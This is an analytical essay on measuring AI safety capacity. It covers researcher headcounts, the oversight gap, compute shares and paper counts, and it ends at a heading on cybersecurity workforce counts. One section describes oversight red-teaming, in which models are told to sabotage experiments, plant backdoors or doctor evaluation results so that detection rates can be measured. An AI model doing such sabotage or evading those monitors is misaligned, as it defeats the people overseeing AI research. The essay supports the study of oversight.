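# Measuring AI safety capacity: counting researchers or testing oversight

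## What headcount and demonstrated oversight each measure

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or goals that nobody meant to give them. Alignment research, a branch of AI safety, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do safety work, and people often ask whether there is enough of it.

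AI safety capacity can mean how many people work on AI safety, or how well those people can check AI systems, such as whether they would notice something wrong with a new model or with a week's worth of code that an AI system wrote. Headcount is usually given as a single figure. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), for example, estimated roughly 1,100 full-time workers, including policy and advocacy staff. There is no similar figure to look up for what those people can check. Finding out requires a test, an inspection, or a real failure that somebody either caught or missed.

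### Counting people

Headcount is the number of people who work on something, whatever share of their time they give it. The full-time equivalent (FTE) adjusts for that share. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development (R&D), defines FTE as the hours actually spent on R&D in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. A full-time employee who spends 30 per cent of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40 per cent contract who spends 60 per cent of working time on research and works for half the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

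Statisticians want both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) because each is misleading on its own. A professor who spends one day a week on AI safety adds 1 to the headcount and 0.2 to the FTE total. Counting only people whose main job is research misses the professor's day, while counting everyone who ever works on the subject inflates the total. The OECD therefore treats FTE as the main figure for comparing countries, and advises leaving out people who give less than a tenth of a working year, about 20 days. A person with two employers also tends to appear twice in headcounts. According to Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, only some countries include outside contributors in their headcounts.

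The OECD manual counts no person as more than one FTE in a year, a convention that matters more now than it did in 2015. A researcher who directs a group of AI agents and does three times as much work as before still counts as one FTE, and the agents count as zero.

Headcount and FTE are input measures, meaning they measure what goes into the work rather than what it achieves. Money and computing power are also inputs, and one input can grow without the others. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to direct about $1 billion to AI grants in 2026, but says in its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that money is going unspent because of a shortage of staff who can vet grants. One commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could use more money immediately.

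Career advisers use headcounts to argue that one more person would make a difference. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the main challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change, and offers this as evidence of neglect. An earlier figure from the same organisation, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2023), appeared under the heading "Neglectedness estimate".

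Funders try to increase the headcount. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a team that aims to increase the amount of talent working against global catastrophes and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team judges its grants partly by asking people what shaped their careers. In 2023, about 60 per cent of respondents put a programme or organisation it funded among their top four influences. This is decent evidence that the grants move people into the field, but it doesn't show what those people can do once they arrive.

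Governments use the same kind of figure for research in general. Eurostat lists national governments and the European Commission's research department among the heaviest users of its R&D data. AI companies have the most exact numbers because their personnel departments already record staff by role and salary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how many researchers they have, because a fall could mean AI has taken over part of the work.

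A rough count is enough for most of these purposes. Someone deciding where to send the next recruit or million dollars needs to know which problems have few people working on them, and a 30 per cent error in the count seldom changes the answer. But a regulator deciding whether a company can safely let AI agents help train its next model would learn little from knowing that the company employs 300 safety researchers.

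### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues provide terms for describing the regulator's problem. They study the automation of AI R&D, which is the use of AI systems to propose research ideas, design and run experiments, and analyse the results. As AI does more of this work, the people in charge may lose track of what is happening. Chan and colleagues define an actor's oversight of the process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

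Oversight capacity is the ability to do this. It includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much of it anybody actually does. Oversight demand is how much the situation calls for, which depends on how often the AI systems err, how much they produce and what a mistake would cost. The quantity that Chan and colleagues ultimately care about is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

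Capacity is not part of that subtraction. It limits how much oversight an organisation can achieve, but the organisation may achieve much less. There are also no units for these quantities. Oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much of either to give up, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand instead of setting an absolute level. In practice, an analyst can hope to establish whether the gap is widening or narrowing, but not how wide it is.

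Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons why organisations with the capacity for oversight may not use it. Time pressure is another reason. They also point out that when AI takes over routine coding, researchers could use the saved hours to review its work, but could equally use them to build more capable systems, which raises demand for oversight.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Losing the ability reduces researchers' capacity, while losing only the will reduces what they achieve with it. Selsam can presumably still read code, and a headcount includes him whether he reads it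 or not. His account alone is weak evidence about the industry, but the paper also found a related pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the output of code rose while human reviewers left fewer comments per line.

Demand for human oversight can rise or fall while headcount stays the same. Automated researchers work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. If AI progress speeds up as a result, each decision may also carry higher stakes. But demand could fall if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people, or if AI tools do part of the oversight.

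Demonstrated oversight capability is the part of capacity that an organisation has shown in a test, an inspection or a real case. It excludes anything a team may be able to do but has not yet been asked to show. It also differs from oversight achieved, because a team may perform well in a test and then neglect oversight in its daily work.

### Headcount, red-teaming and defect counts

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, including researcher headcount, staged attacks on oversight, and counts of missed defects.

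| Metric | What it counts | What it informs | Feasibility, as Chan and colleagues rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount (Metric 11) | Researchers by team and seniority, with a proxy for performance | Capacity and oversight achieved | Moderate to high |
| Oversight red-teaming (Metric 3) | Share of staged subversion attempts that overseers detect | Capacity | Low to moderate |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives (Metric 9) | Share of AI-generated outputs with defects, and time until discovery | Oversight achieved and demand | Low to moderate |

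Headcount provides evidence about two quantities and red-teaming about only one, but the links from headcount are loose. With fewer researchers, fewer people can review, and they will probably review less, though Chan and colleagues say only that a decrease "could" have these effects. They would split the count by team and leave out marketing and legal staff, along with people who build products on top of existing models. Even a careful count can be hard to interpret, because headcount could hold steady or climb while machines take over most of the tasks. Human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, since AI multiplies what each person gets done.

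Red-teaming means having people try to make a system or an organisation fail. Here they try to make the oversight fail. Testers build a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's working environment. They instruct or train a model to misbehave inside it by sabotaging experiments, planting backdoors (hidden ways into a program) or doctoring evaluation results. They log every attempt and detection, then report the percentage caught, overall and for each kind of task. Of the fourteen metrics, this detection rate comes closest to measuring demonstrated oversight capability. Because the attacks are staged, it measures only capacity. Overseers who catch nine in ten staged attacks may watch less closely during ordinary work. The drill also doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

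Retrospectives provide evidence about oversight of routine work. A company takes a random sample of what its AI systems produced, such as proposed code changes or analyses of experiments, and records whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up, how severe they were and when somebody found them. If defects become more frequent, the oversight gap has probably widened, and if the level of review has stayed the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. However, the count includes only defects that somebody finds, so a low rate can mean either good work or poor searching. Chan and colleagues warn that checks designed around human mistakes may miss the ones AI makes.

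Red-teaming needs a replica of the company's own infrastructure, and retrospectives need its defect records. Outsiders can see part of a company's headcount, on LinkedIn for example, and Chan and colleagues name headcount as one of two feasible starting points for third parties. This convenience probably explains much of why public discussion of safety capacity focuses on headcount. Chan and colleagues do not argue that tests should replace headcount. They wrote about R&D inside AI companies, not the size of the safety field, and they recommend combining the metrics because each has different weaknesses.

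Bodkin and colleagues object that the metrics have no thresholds, so a company could report all of them faithfully and still not know at what value it should stop. They also read oversight red-teaming as mainly a test of automated monitors, which leaves out whether the humans in charge understand the work. The objection about thresholds seems right. The reading of red-teaming is a little narrow, since Chan and colleagues don't exclude human reviewers from the exercise, but understanding is half of their definition of oversight and none of the fourteen metrics measures it directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose filling this gap with oral examinations, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI, and work on it stops if they cannot.

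Headcount and detection rate can rank teams in opposite orders. In a hypothetical audit, two teams examine the same model, in which a referee has planted twenty flaws. The Harbour team has 200 people, who can only send the model prompts and read its replies, as any customer can. The Mill team has eight people, who can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Harbour finds five flaws (25 per cent) and Mill finds fourteen (70 per cent), although Harbour has 25 times as many people.

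Access made the difference, and staff lists don't record it. Real auditing proposals grade access. Bodkin and colleagues, for example, describe a scheme by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance. At every level above the lowest, auditors get deep access for months and may interview staff about how things work in practice.

The numbers above make testing look like the better measure, but other numbers would make headcount look better. If both teams have the same access and a proper audit takes eight people six weeks, Mill can audit eight or nine models a year, while Harbour, split into 25 groups, can audit more than two hundred. A detection rate measures how well a team checks what it examines. Coverage, the share of AI activity that any person or monitoring system examines, still depends partly on the number of people.

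### Research and checking

The Harbour and Mill teams both check systems, while much of what people call the AI safety field invents methods, some of which checkers may use years later.

Statisticians have long separated research from routine work in other sciences. The OECD counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. This definition excludes routine blood tests for medical check-ups and daily temperature records, but includes a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug and investigations of new ways to measure temperature. By the same reasoning, developing a new technique for reading a model's activations is research, but running an established set of safety tests before each release is not, however skilled and necessary that work is.

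Field-size figures usually count people who do safety research together with people who check AI systems. McAleese's technical total includes an estimated 50 full-time equivalents at the UK AI Security Institute, which he classes under evaluations, and two at CORAL, which works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The boundary between research and checking is also less clear in AI than in a hospital laboratory, because AI tests stop being informative as models improve. Chan and colleagues note that a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, meaning that it scored too high for them to measure further improvement. Evaluators then have to devise harder tests, so the same person may do research one month and checking the next.

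A detection rate is a good measure of checking, because a referee can plant flaws in a definite object, know the right answer, and give two teams the same test. Headcount adds little beyond the volume of checking. For research, headcount is usually more informative than a detection rate, because nobody can plant the discovery that a theorist ought to make. Chan and colleagues observe that the most important contributions are often hard to predict or measure, with long unproductive stretches before a breakthrough. FTEs are a crude measure of such work, but they at least record that people are attempting it. The eight people at Mill could do little with a model's activations without techniques that others had spent years inventing, and for most of those years the inventors would have had no detection rate to report.

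## Counts of safety researchers, money and papers

Stephen McAleese counted the AI safety field in 2022 and again in September 2025, and both times he published the list of organisations behind his totals. The 1,100 full-time workers mentioned earlier come from the second count. Several readers looked up their own workplaces in the lists and told him where he was wrong. Their corrections and the changes between the two lists are a better guide to how reliable such counts are than the totals.

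### Two lists of organisations

For the 2022 estimate, McAleese defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This excluded the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. He listed 21 technical organisations and research groups and 12 non-technical ones, then estimated how many FTEs did safety research at each. He trusted staff pages on their websites most, then what employees told him, then counts of authors on papers and posts, and finally LinkedIn. For each organisation or group, he gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating.

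To include researchers who belonged to none of these organisations, McAleese looked up where everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in the previous six months worked. A commenter had pointed out that an earlier version counted many of these people twice, because most of the prominent posters worked at organisations already on the list. About 80 people remained after the check, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. They made up the largest row in the table, more than three times the size of the next.

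McAleese gave totals of 277 for the technical rows and 86 for the non-technical ones, which he rounded to 300 and 100. His range for the combined total, 140 to 761, is the sum of all the lower bounds and the sum of all the upper bounds, which is a pessimistic way to combine errors. If the errors at different organisations were independent, high guesses would partly cancel low ones, and the technical range would shrink from 99–558 to roughly 200–375. But the wide range is safer to use, because one person made all the guesses in the same way, and a method that misses people at one large company probably misses them at others too.

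The 2025 list is longer, with 67 active technical organisations employing 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones employing 500. McAleese found organisations through ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent outputs before making what he called an intuitive guess of its size. The 2025 tables have no lower and upper bounds. The largest technical entries are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese told a commenter that this was a mistake and promised to remove the duplicate. An error like this can change the technical total by over 6 per cent.

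The second list also covers a wider range of work. Its technical half includes research on misuse and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Its non-technical half includes campaign groups such as Pause AI (20 FTEs) and ControlAI (10), whereas in 2022 McAleese had set out to count researchers. Part of the increase from 400 to 1,100 therefore comes from a change in what he counted.

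### What the growth rate measures

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data for 2010 to 2025 and reported that FTEs grew by 21 per cent a year. He had only each organisation's 2025 size, so he used that number for every year since the organisation started. Google DeepMind, for example, dates from 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in his table, so he counted 30 DeepMind safety researchers in 2010.

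That is clearly wrong, and McAleese agreed when a commenter raised it. The commenter, who had been around in 2015, would have guessed that at most 30 people did this kind of research then. The curve shows about 50, more than half of them at DeepMind. It changes only when an organisation opens or closes, so it misses hiring at existing organisations, which is how most fields grow. The 21 per cent figure mostly reflects how often people have founded safety organisations, weighted by how large those organisations later became.

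In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from nothing to its size at the time, which gave growth of 28 per cent a year. This assumption seems more realistic for a typical non-profit, though it fits badly where an organisation grew quickly and then levelled off. About a year and a half later, Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for an updated number, and McAleese applied the 28 per cent to his old total of 400, which gives about 580. He added that academic safety research had probably grown faster than the organisations on his list, so the true number could be much higher.

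A simpler approach is to compare the two published totals. Going from 300 to 600 technical FTEs in three years means growth of about 26 per cent a year. The unrounded totals of 277 and 604 give 30 per cent, so rounding lowers the rate by four percentage points. The methods differ much more for non-technical work, where McAleese's fitted model gives about 30 per cent a year but going from 100 to 500 in three years requires 71 per cent.

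Comparing totals avoids the invented history but brings in the changes to the list. The two technical tables can be matched row by row, using a version of the 2025 analysis that gives 620 active FTEs instead of 604:

| Technical FTEs | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations on both lists | 168 | 243 |
| Organisations that started after 2022 | 0 | 238 |
| Older organisations missing from the 2022 list | 0 | 143 |
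| Independent researchers and others found through the Alignment Forum | 80 | 0 |
| Organisations that closed or dropped off the list | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 278 | 624 |

(The 2022 rows add up to 278, one more than the total of 277 that McAleese printed beneath them, and the 2025 rows add up to 624, four more than his 620. The 243 includes both entries for Apart Research.)

About 143 of the FTEs in 2025 belong to groups that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had left out, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20, so they reflect wider inclusion rather than growth. However, the 2025 list has no row for independent researchers, which removes 80 people who presumably didn't all stop working. Together, the two changes add about 63 FTEs, a little under a fifth of the apparent increase.

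The field's growth rate depends on how large the omitted groups were in 2022, which nobody recorded. If they were already at their 2025 size, technical FTEs grew by about 20 per cent a year, leaving out the independents and the larger Apart entry. Leaving the omitted groups out of both years gives just over 30 per cent. That is probably too high, because the more thorough search in 2025 would still have picked up small new organisations that the 2022 search would have missed. The 26 per cent from the rounded totals falls between the two, partly by luck.

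One reader estimated that AI capabilities research was growing at 30 to 40 per cent a year and concluded that safety was falling behind. That may well be true, but a range of 20 to 30 per cent for safety research, with a weak upper end, can't establish it, and the 21 per cent figure derived from founding dates certainly can't.

The non-technical increase is harder to interpret, and its 71 per cent growth rate isn't a reliable measure of hiring. About 128 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 non-technical table are at older organisations that were missing in 2022. Some rows also grew because McAleese judged them differently. In 2022 he cut his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge to 4 after commenters objected. In 2025 he listed it at 25, and somebody who works there replied that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to risks from very advanced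 AI, which would bring the figure down to about 6.

If either of the technical rates continued from September 2025, the technical total would be roughly 770 to 810 by December 2026. These projections carry forward every omission in the 2025 list.

### How many people the list misses

Another reader tried to use McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people his count missed. The 2022 curve showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 curve showed more than 100 for the same year. Since the revisions to past years consistently went upwards, the reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If the same thing is happening now, the reader inferred, the true total is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600.

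McAleese attributed the revisions to including more organisations, as the reader suspected, and to changing the model. The new model gives each organisation its full present size from the year it started, which raises the estimate for every past year even if the list stays the same. This undermines the reader's arithmetic, because part of the jump in the 2016 figure came from the model and not from newly discovered people.

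The reader's conclusion still looks about right at its lower end. The older groups missing from the 2022 list had 143 FTEs in 2025, about half of the 2022 technical total. Some of these groups were surely smaller in 2022, and a few of their members may have been among the 80 independents, so half is close to the most that such omissions could add. This excludes people whom both lists missed.

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations. The count therefore omits university researchers who work only on safety in an ordinary computer science department, as well as those who split their week between safety and general work on language models. The same commenter said that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical FTEs where the list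 showed 10. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the list showed 30. Insiders who corrected the technical rows in 2025 generally raised them, while those who corrected the non-technical rows tended to lower them or question their relevance. The technical total is probably too low, and the non-technical total could be wrong in either direction.

The counts for AI companies are the most doubtful. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety FTEs and OpenAI 15. When a commenter was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, he explained that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), judging partly by their published research. He acknowledged that many other staff could sometimes work on safety. Anthropic writes that hundreds of its people do safeguarding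 work, in a passage about risks that range from cyberattacks to misinformation. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's probably includes people who block misuse of its products and protect its systems, few of whom would call themselves alignment researchers. Companies have their own reasons for deciding whose job counts as safety, and the definition they choose can change the total substantially. For example, using 300 for Anthropic instead of 40 would raise McAleese's technical total from 604 to 864.

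Other estimates differ for similar reasons. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,500. Their more recent figure is a few thousand, compared with McAleese's 1,100. If he undercounted the technical side by 50 to 100 per cent, correcting that and adding some of the company staff he left out would bring his total to around 2,000. The remaining difference could easily come from counting people instead of FTEs and from including work on a wider range of AI problems.

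Training programmes offer another way to estimate the size of the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 people who completed AI safety fellowships, which are short research placements under a mentor. More than 200 of them came from MATS, one of the largest programmes. Adding all these people to the headcount would double-count the many who already work at listed organisations and include others who have left the field. The post suggests that someone could use the data to measure retention one, two and three years after a fellowship. The results would show how much of the money spent on training produces people who work on AI safety.

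### Money

Spending, like headcount, is an input measure, but it is also hard to assign to a year. A donor may pledge money in one year, approve a grant in the next and pay it out over three more. A $30 million grant for three years of work can appear in a table as $30 million in its first year or as $10 million in each of three. If the recipient hands out part of it as smaller grants, adding up all the grants counts that part twice.

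Philanthropy is the easiest part of safety funding to track. Coefficient Giving expects to direct $1 billion to AI in 2026, but a shortage of grantmakers may leave some of it unspent. Grants already made, such as the $150 million or more from its capacity-building team in 2025, are firmer evidence. Manifund's *Trace* database compiles AI safety grants from public sources, so it can show who funded whom, but it will miss donors who give privately and companies' spending on their own safety work.

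Dividing the money by the headcount is a useful check on both. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion went entirely to the 1,100 FTEs on McAleese's list, each would have about $900,000 for the year. Most non-profits pay far less than that per employee, and many people on the list are paid by companies, universities or governments and need no grant. So the field is much bigger than the list, or a large part of the money goes to things a headcount leaves out, such as computing power and campaigns, or some of it will not be spent this year. Probably all three are true to some degree.

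In 2023, Britain announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The sum covered staff, computing and other costs and wasn't an annual budget, so it can't be compared with a year of philanthropic grants without adjustment. McAleese's tables list 75 full-time-equivalent staff at the institute, 50 of them technical.

Company pledges have proved the least reliable measure. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Counting the pledge as safety capacity would have meant recording a large increase that did not happen.

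### Shares of computing power

Anthropic has since published figures for computing power it had already used. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they divide computing power between different kinds of work, how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the one week it examined, 13 to 20 July. The share was about 12 per cent within the research and development that AI systems carried out.

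Anthropic calls the percentages conservative because it left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. It also warned that the share doesn't represent the whole safety effort, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. A team that studies a model's internal activity or works on theory may use very little computing power even if its work is good, while one large training run can use more than hundreds of researchers do.

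The share of computing devoted to safety can also fall while the amount rises. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At fourfold annual growth, a company could halve the safety share in a year and still double the amount of safety computing.

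The 6 per cent applies only to computing for research and development, while part of Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter pays for running models for customers. Multiplying the two, which gives $600 million a quarter, therefore overstates the computing spent on safety research. If half of the $10 billion went to research and development (an assumption made only to show the scale), the safety part would be $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, which is more than Coefficient Giving expects to direct to AI in 2026. Even a quarter of that $1.2 billion would be comparable to the larger philanthropic programmes, and a count of researchers includes none of this spending.

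Computing power is an attractive measure because outsiders may be able to check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor could compare the company's total with its chips and electricity. The split between safety and other research is much harder to verify, because someone has to decide what each computing job was for. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could be safety research or product development. Anthropic's rule excludes such mixed work from safety, but another company could count all of it and report a safety share of 30 per cent without lying.

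*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, suggests a way around this. It proposes that companies devote at least a minimum share of computing power to safety, and that third-party auditors with extensive internal access check how they allocate it. The auditors would make sure that the company publishes all code and outputs from the reserved share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share to improve its products would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. The idea is clever because auditors can check whether work has been published without having to judge whether it counts as safety. Its weak point is the exceptions. Some safety research, such as work on how a model might help build a biological weapon, shouldn't be published, and a company could try to hide ordinary research among these exceptions.

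Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes, and they cover one week in July, which is a small sample. They are still better evidence than a pledge, and other companies could repeat them fairly easily if they agreed on a definition.

### Papers

Counts of published papers cover work by the academics whom McAleese's list leaves out. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Their number grew 38-fold but their share only about 13-fold, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Most of the increase in safety papers came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

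A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. In the first stage, it sorted each paper into one of four groups: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Keyword searches would have worked poorly here, since "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. The model kept doubtful papers at this stage, and 3,172 passed as safety papers. In the second stage, it scored how central safety was to each of these, and Silva dropped those where safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

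To test the labels, Silva ran a sample through a second model from another developer. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of the first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper and 85 per cent of the second-stage decisions. But most papers pass the second stage, so two models that guessed "pass" nearly every time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, which is moderate at best. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 second-stage disagreements. Counting every paper that passed the first stage gives the same curve, one and a half to two percentage points higher, so a stricter or looser rule would change the 6.4 per cent but not the steep rise.

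From 2020 to 2025 the number of safety papers doubled every year on average, while McAleese's count of technical FTEs took about three years to double. Part of the difference may come from authors who now describe older kinds of work as safety research. The two counts also cover different people. In 2025 there were more than two safety papers at these ten conferences for every technical FTE on McAleese's list. A group of 600 could hardly have written so many, since machine-learning papers usually have several authors and many people on the list publish elsewhere or not at all. This is some of the best evidence that his list misses a large number of academics, even if most of them spend only part of their time on safety.

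Paper counts depend on the definition of safety as much as headcounts do. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, modelled on AI companies' own safety frameworks. It covered papers on the danger that very capable systems might pursue the wrong goals, escape human control, help people do serious harm or cause a catastrophe, including work on how such systems function internally. Silva put research on discrimination or privacy under ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025. Counting both would nearly double the field. The paper mainly argues that this boundary hides harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and only 8 mention race at all. Silva admits that the definitions push research on racial bias into ethics, and so also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of which group a paper was in. This matters for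 any measure of safety capacity, because a field can look large under one definition of harm while almost nobody works on the harms that fall outside it.

Interpretability, red-teaming and methods for training models to behave well make up 72 per cent of the safety papers. In six years of conferences there were only 13 papers mainly about auditing and third-party evaluation, 18 on monitoring and 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities. Another 113 dealt with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated scores, while 0.8 per cent used evidence from deployed systems. So most of the growth in papers is in research on models, and only a small part is in checking AI systems in use. These counts may understate the amount of checking, because companies and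 government institutes often publish evaluations on their own websites instead of submitting them to conferences.

Papers also appear a year or more after people choose their topics, so fellowship projects provide earlier information. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and mentors from four programmes in late 2026 and sorted them by research theme, treating each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Garg had been applying for AI safety jobs, mostly without success, so a count of people in the field can leave out some who want to join it.

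### What counting is good for

Despite these objections, the counts are still worth having, and they take few resources to produce. McAleese compiled his totals alone with a browser, without access to a company's systems or permission to run a test. He could repeat the exercise three years later, and because he published every row, others can see and correct the errors described above. Outsiders would find it much harder to dispute a detection rate from a confidential audit.

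Counts are also accurate enough for their most common use, which is to argue that AI safety is neglected. McAleese explained in 2022 that he was counting because the value of an extra worker depends on how neglected a field is. People often model this by assuming that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, N, so that one more person adds about 1/N. If the true total is 2,200 instead of 1,100, an additional person is worth half as much as the lower count suggests. That error is serious when comparing AI safety with another small field but hardly matters in a comparison with climate change. One commenter noted that the United Kingdom alone had about 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in 2023, more than 600 times McAleese's total for the world.

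Green jobs are too broad a category for a close comparison, though, because they include people who install and maintain equipment, and AI safety has no obvious equivalent. McAleese replied in the same discussion that the number of people needed for comparable projects varies enormously. The Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while Newton's law of gravitation needed one. Estimating how many people work on a problem is much easier than estimating how many it needs, and the cybersecurity field has had trouble calculating the difference for years.

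Counts also include research that no current test can score, such as agent foundations, which accounts for only 37 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's collection. A funder who thinks the theory might matter can see from a count how few people are attempting it, though the count can't show whether the work will prove essential or useless.

### Weighting people by quality

An obvious complaint is that a count treats everyone alike. McAleese considered this in 2022 with Lotka's law, an old regularity in the number of papers that scientists write. If C people have written one article, the number who have written X articles is about

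C / Xⁿ

where n is usually near 2. For posts on the Alignment Forum he found that n = 2.3 fitted best. With 80 people who had written one post, the formula predicts about 16 with two posts and 6 with three. He then doubled C and found that the total number of posts doubled too, and took this to mean that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

The result follows from the formula, because C multiplies every term. The calculation assumes that newcomers are spread between low and high productivity in the same way as the people already there, so it cannot test whether they are. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from neglect, because if output grows in proportion to numbers, each new person adds the same amount however many are already working, and a small field offers no special advantage. McAleese did caution that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress,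 particularly where researchers can't divide a problem into parts.

A commenter preferred Price's law, under which half of the work is done by a group the size of the square root of the number of contributors. That would be 20 people in a field of 400 and 33 in a field of 1,100. If this holds and the leading researchers stay equally productive, the field's output grew by about two-thirds while its headcount nearly tripled. McAleese came to regard Lotka's law as more accurate, but both laws describe how many things people publish, and neither rests on evidence about the quality of safety research.

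In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, modelled the cost-effectiveness of programmes that train safety researchers. It measured their benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), named after the quality-adjusted life years that health economists use. The model starts with the years that a participant is likely to spend on research and adjusts them for factors such as ability and the relevance of the topic. A programme's benefit is the difference between the adjusted years expected with it and without it. This improves on counting graduates because a programme gets little credit for attracting people who would have done the same work anyway.

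A simplified example with invented weights shows how much the total depends on the weights chosen. Ana spends two years on interpretability. With an ability weight of 3 and a relevance weight of 0.5, she contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 QARYs. Ben spends two years on monitoring AI agents. With an ability weight of 1 and a relevance weight of 2, he contributes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 QARYs. Someone who gave interpretability a relevance weight of 1 would credit Ana with 6 QARYs for the same work and rank her above Ben.

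Informed people disagree about the relevance of research topics by far more than a factor of two. A total in QARYs is therefore likely to be more uncertain than McAleese's headcount, even though QARYs come closer to what a funder wants to know. They are useful for comparing two programmes under one stated set of weights, where a reader can change a weight and see whether the ranking changes. They would be hard to defend as an estimate of the field's total capacity, because checking the ability weights would require an independent record of what the researchers had achieved.

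## What cybersecurity learned from counting its workforce

Cybersecurity employs thousands of times as many people as AI safety. For years ISC2, a non-profit membership body, published an annual estimate of the field's workforce gap, the difference between the workers the field needs and the workers it has. ISC2 also runs professional examinations and awards certifications such as the CISSP, which many employers look for when they hire. It estimated the gap at 3.12 million people in 2020 and 2.72 million in 2021, according to Security Magazine, and roughly 4 million in 2023, according to Fortune. In 2024 it estimated a gap of 4.8 million and a workforce of 5.5 million, and in 2025 it stopped publishing the gap.

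### How ISC2 built the figure

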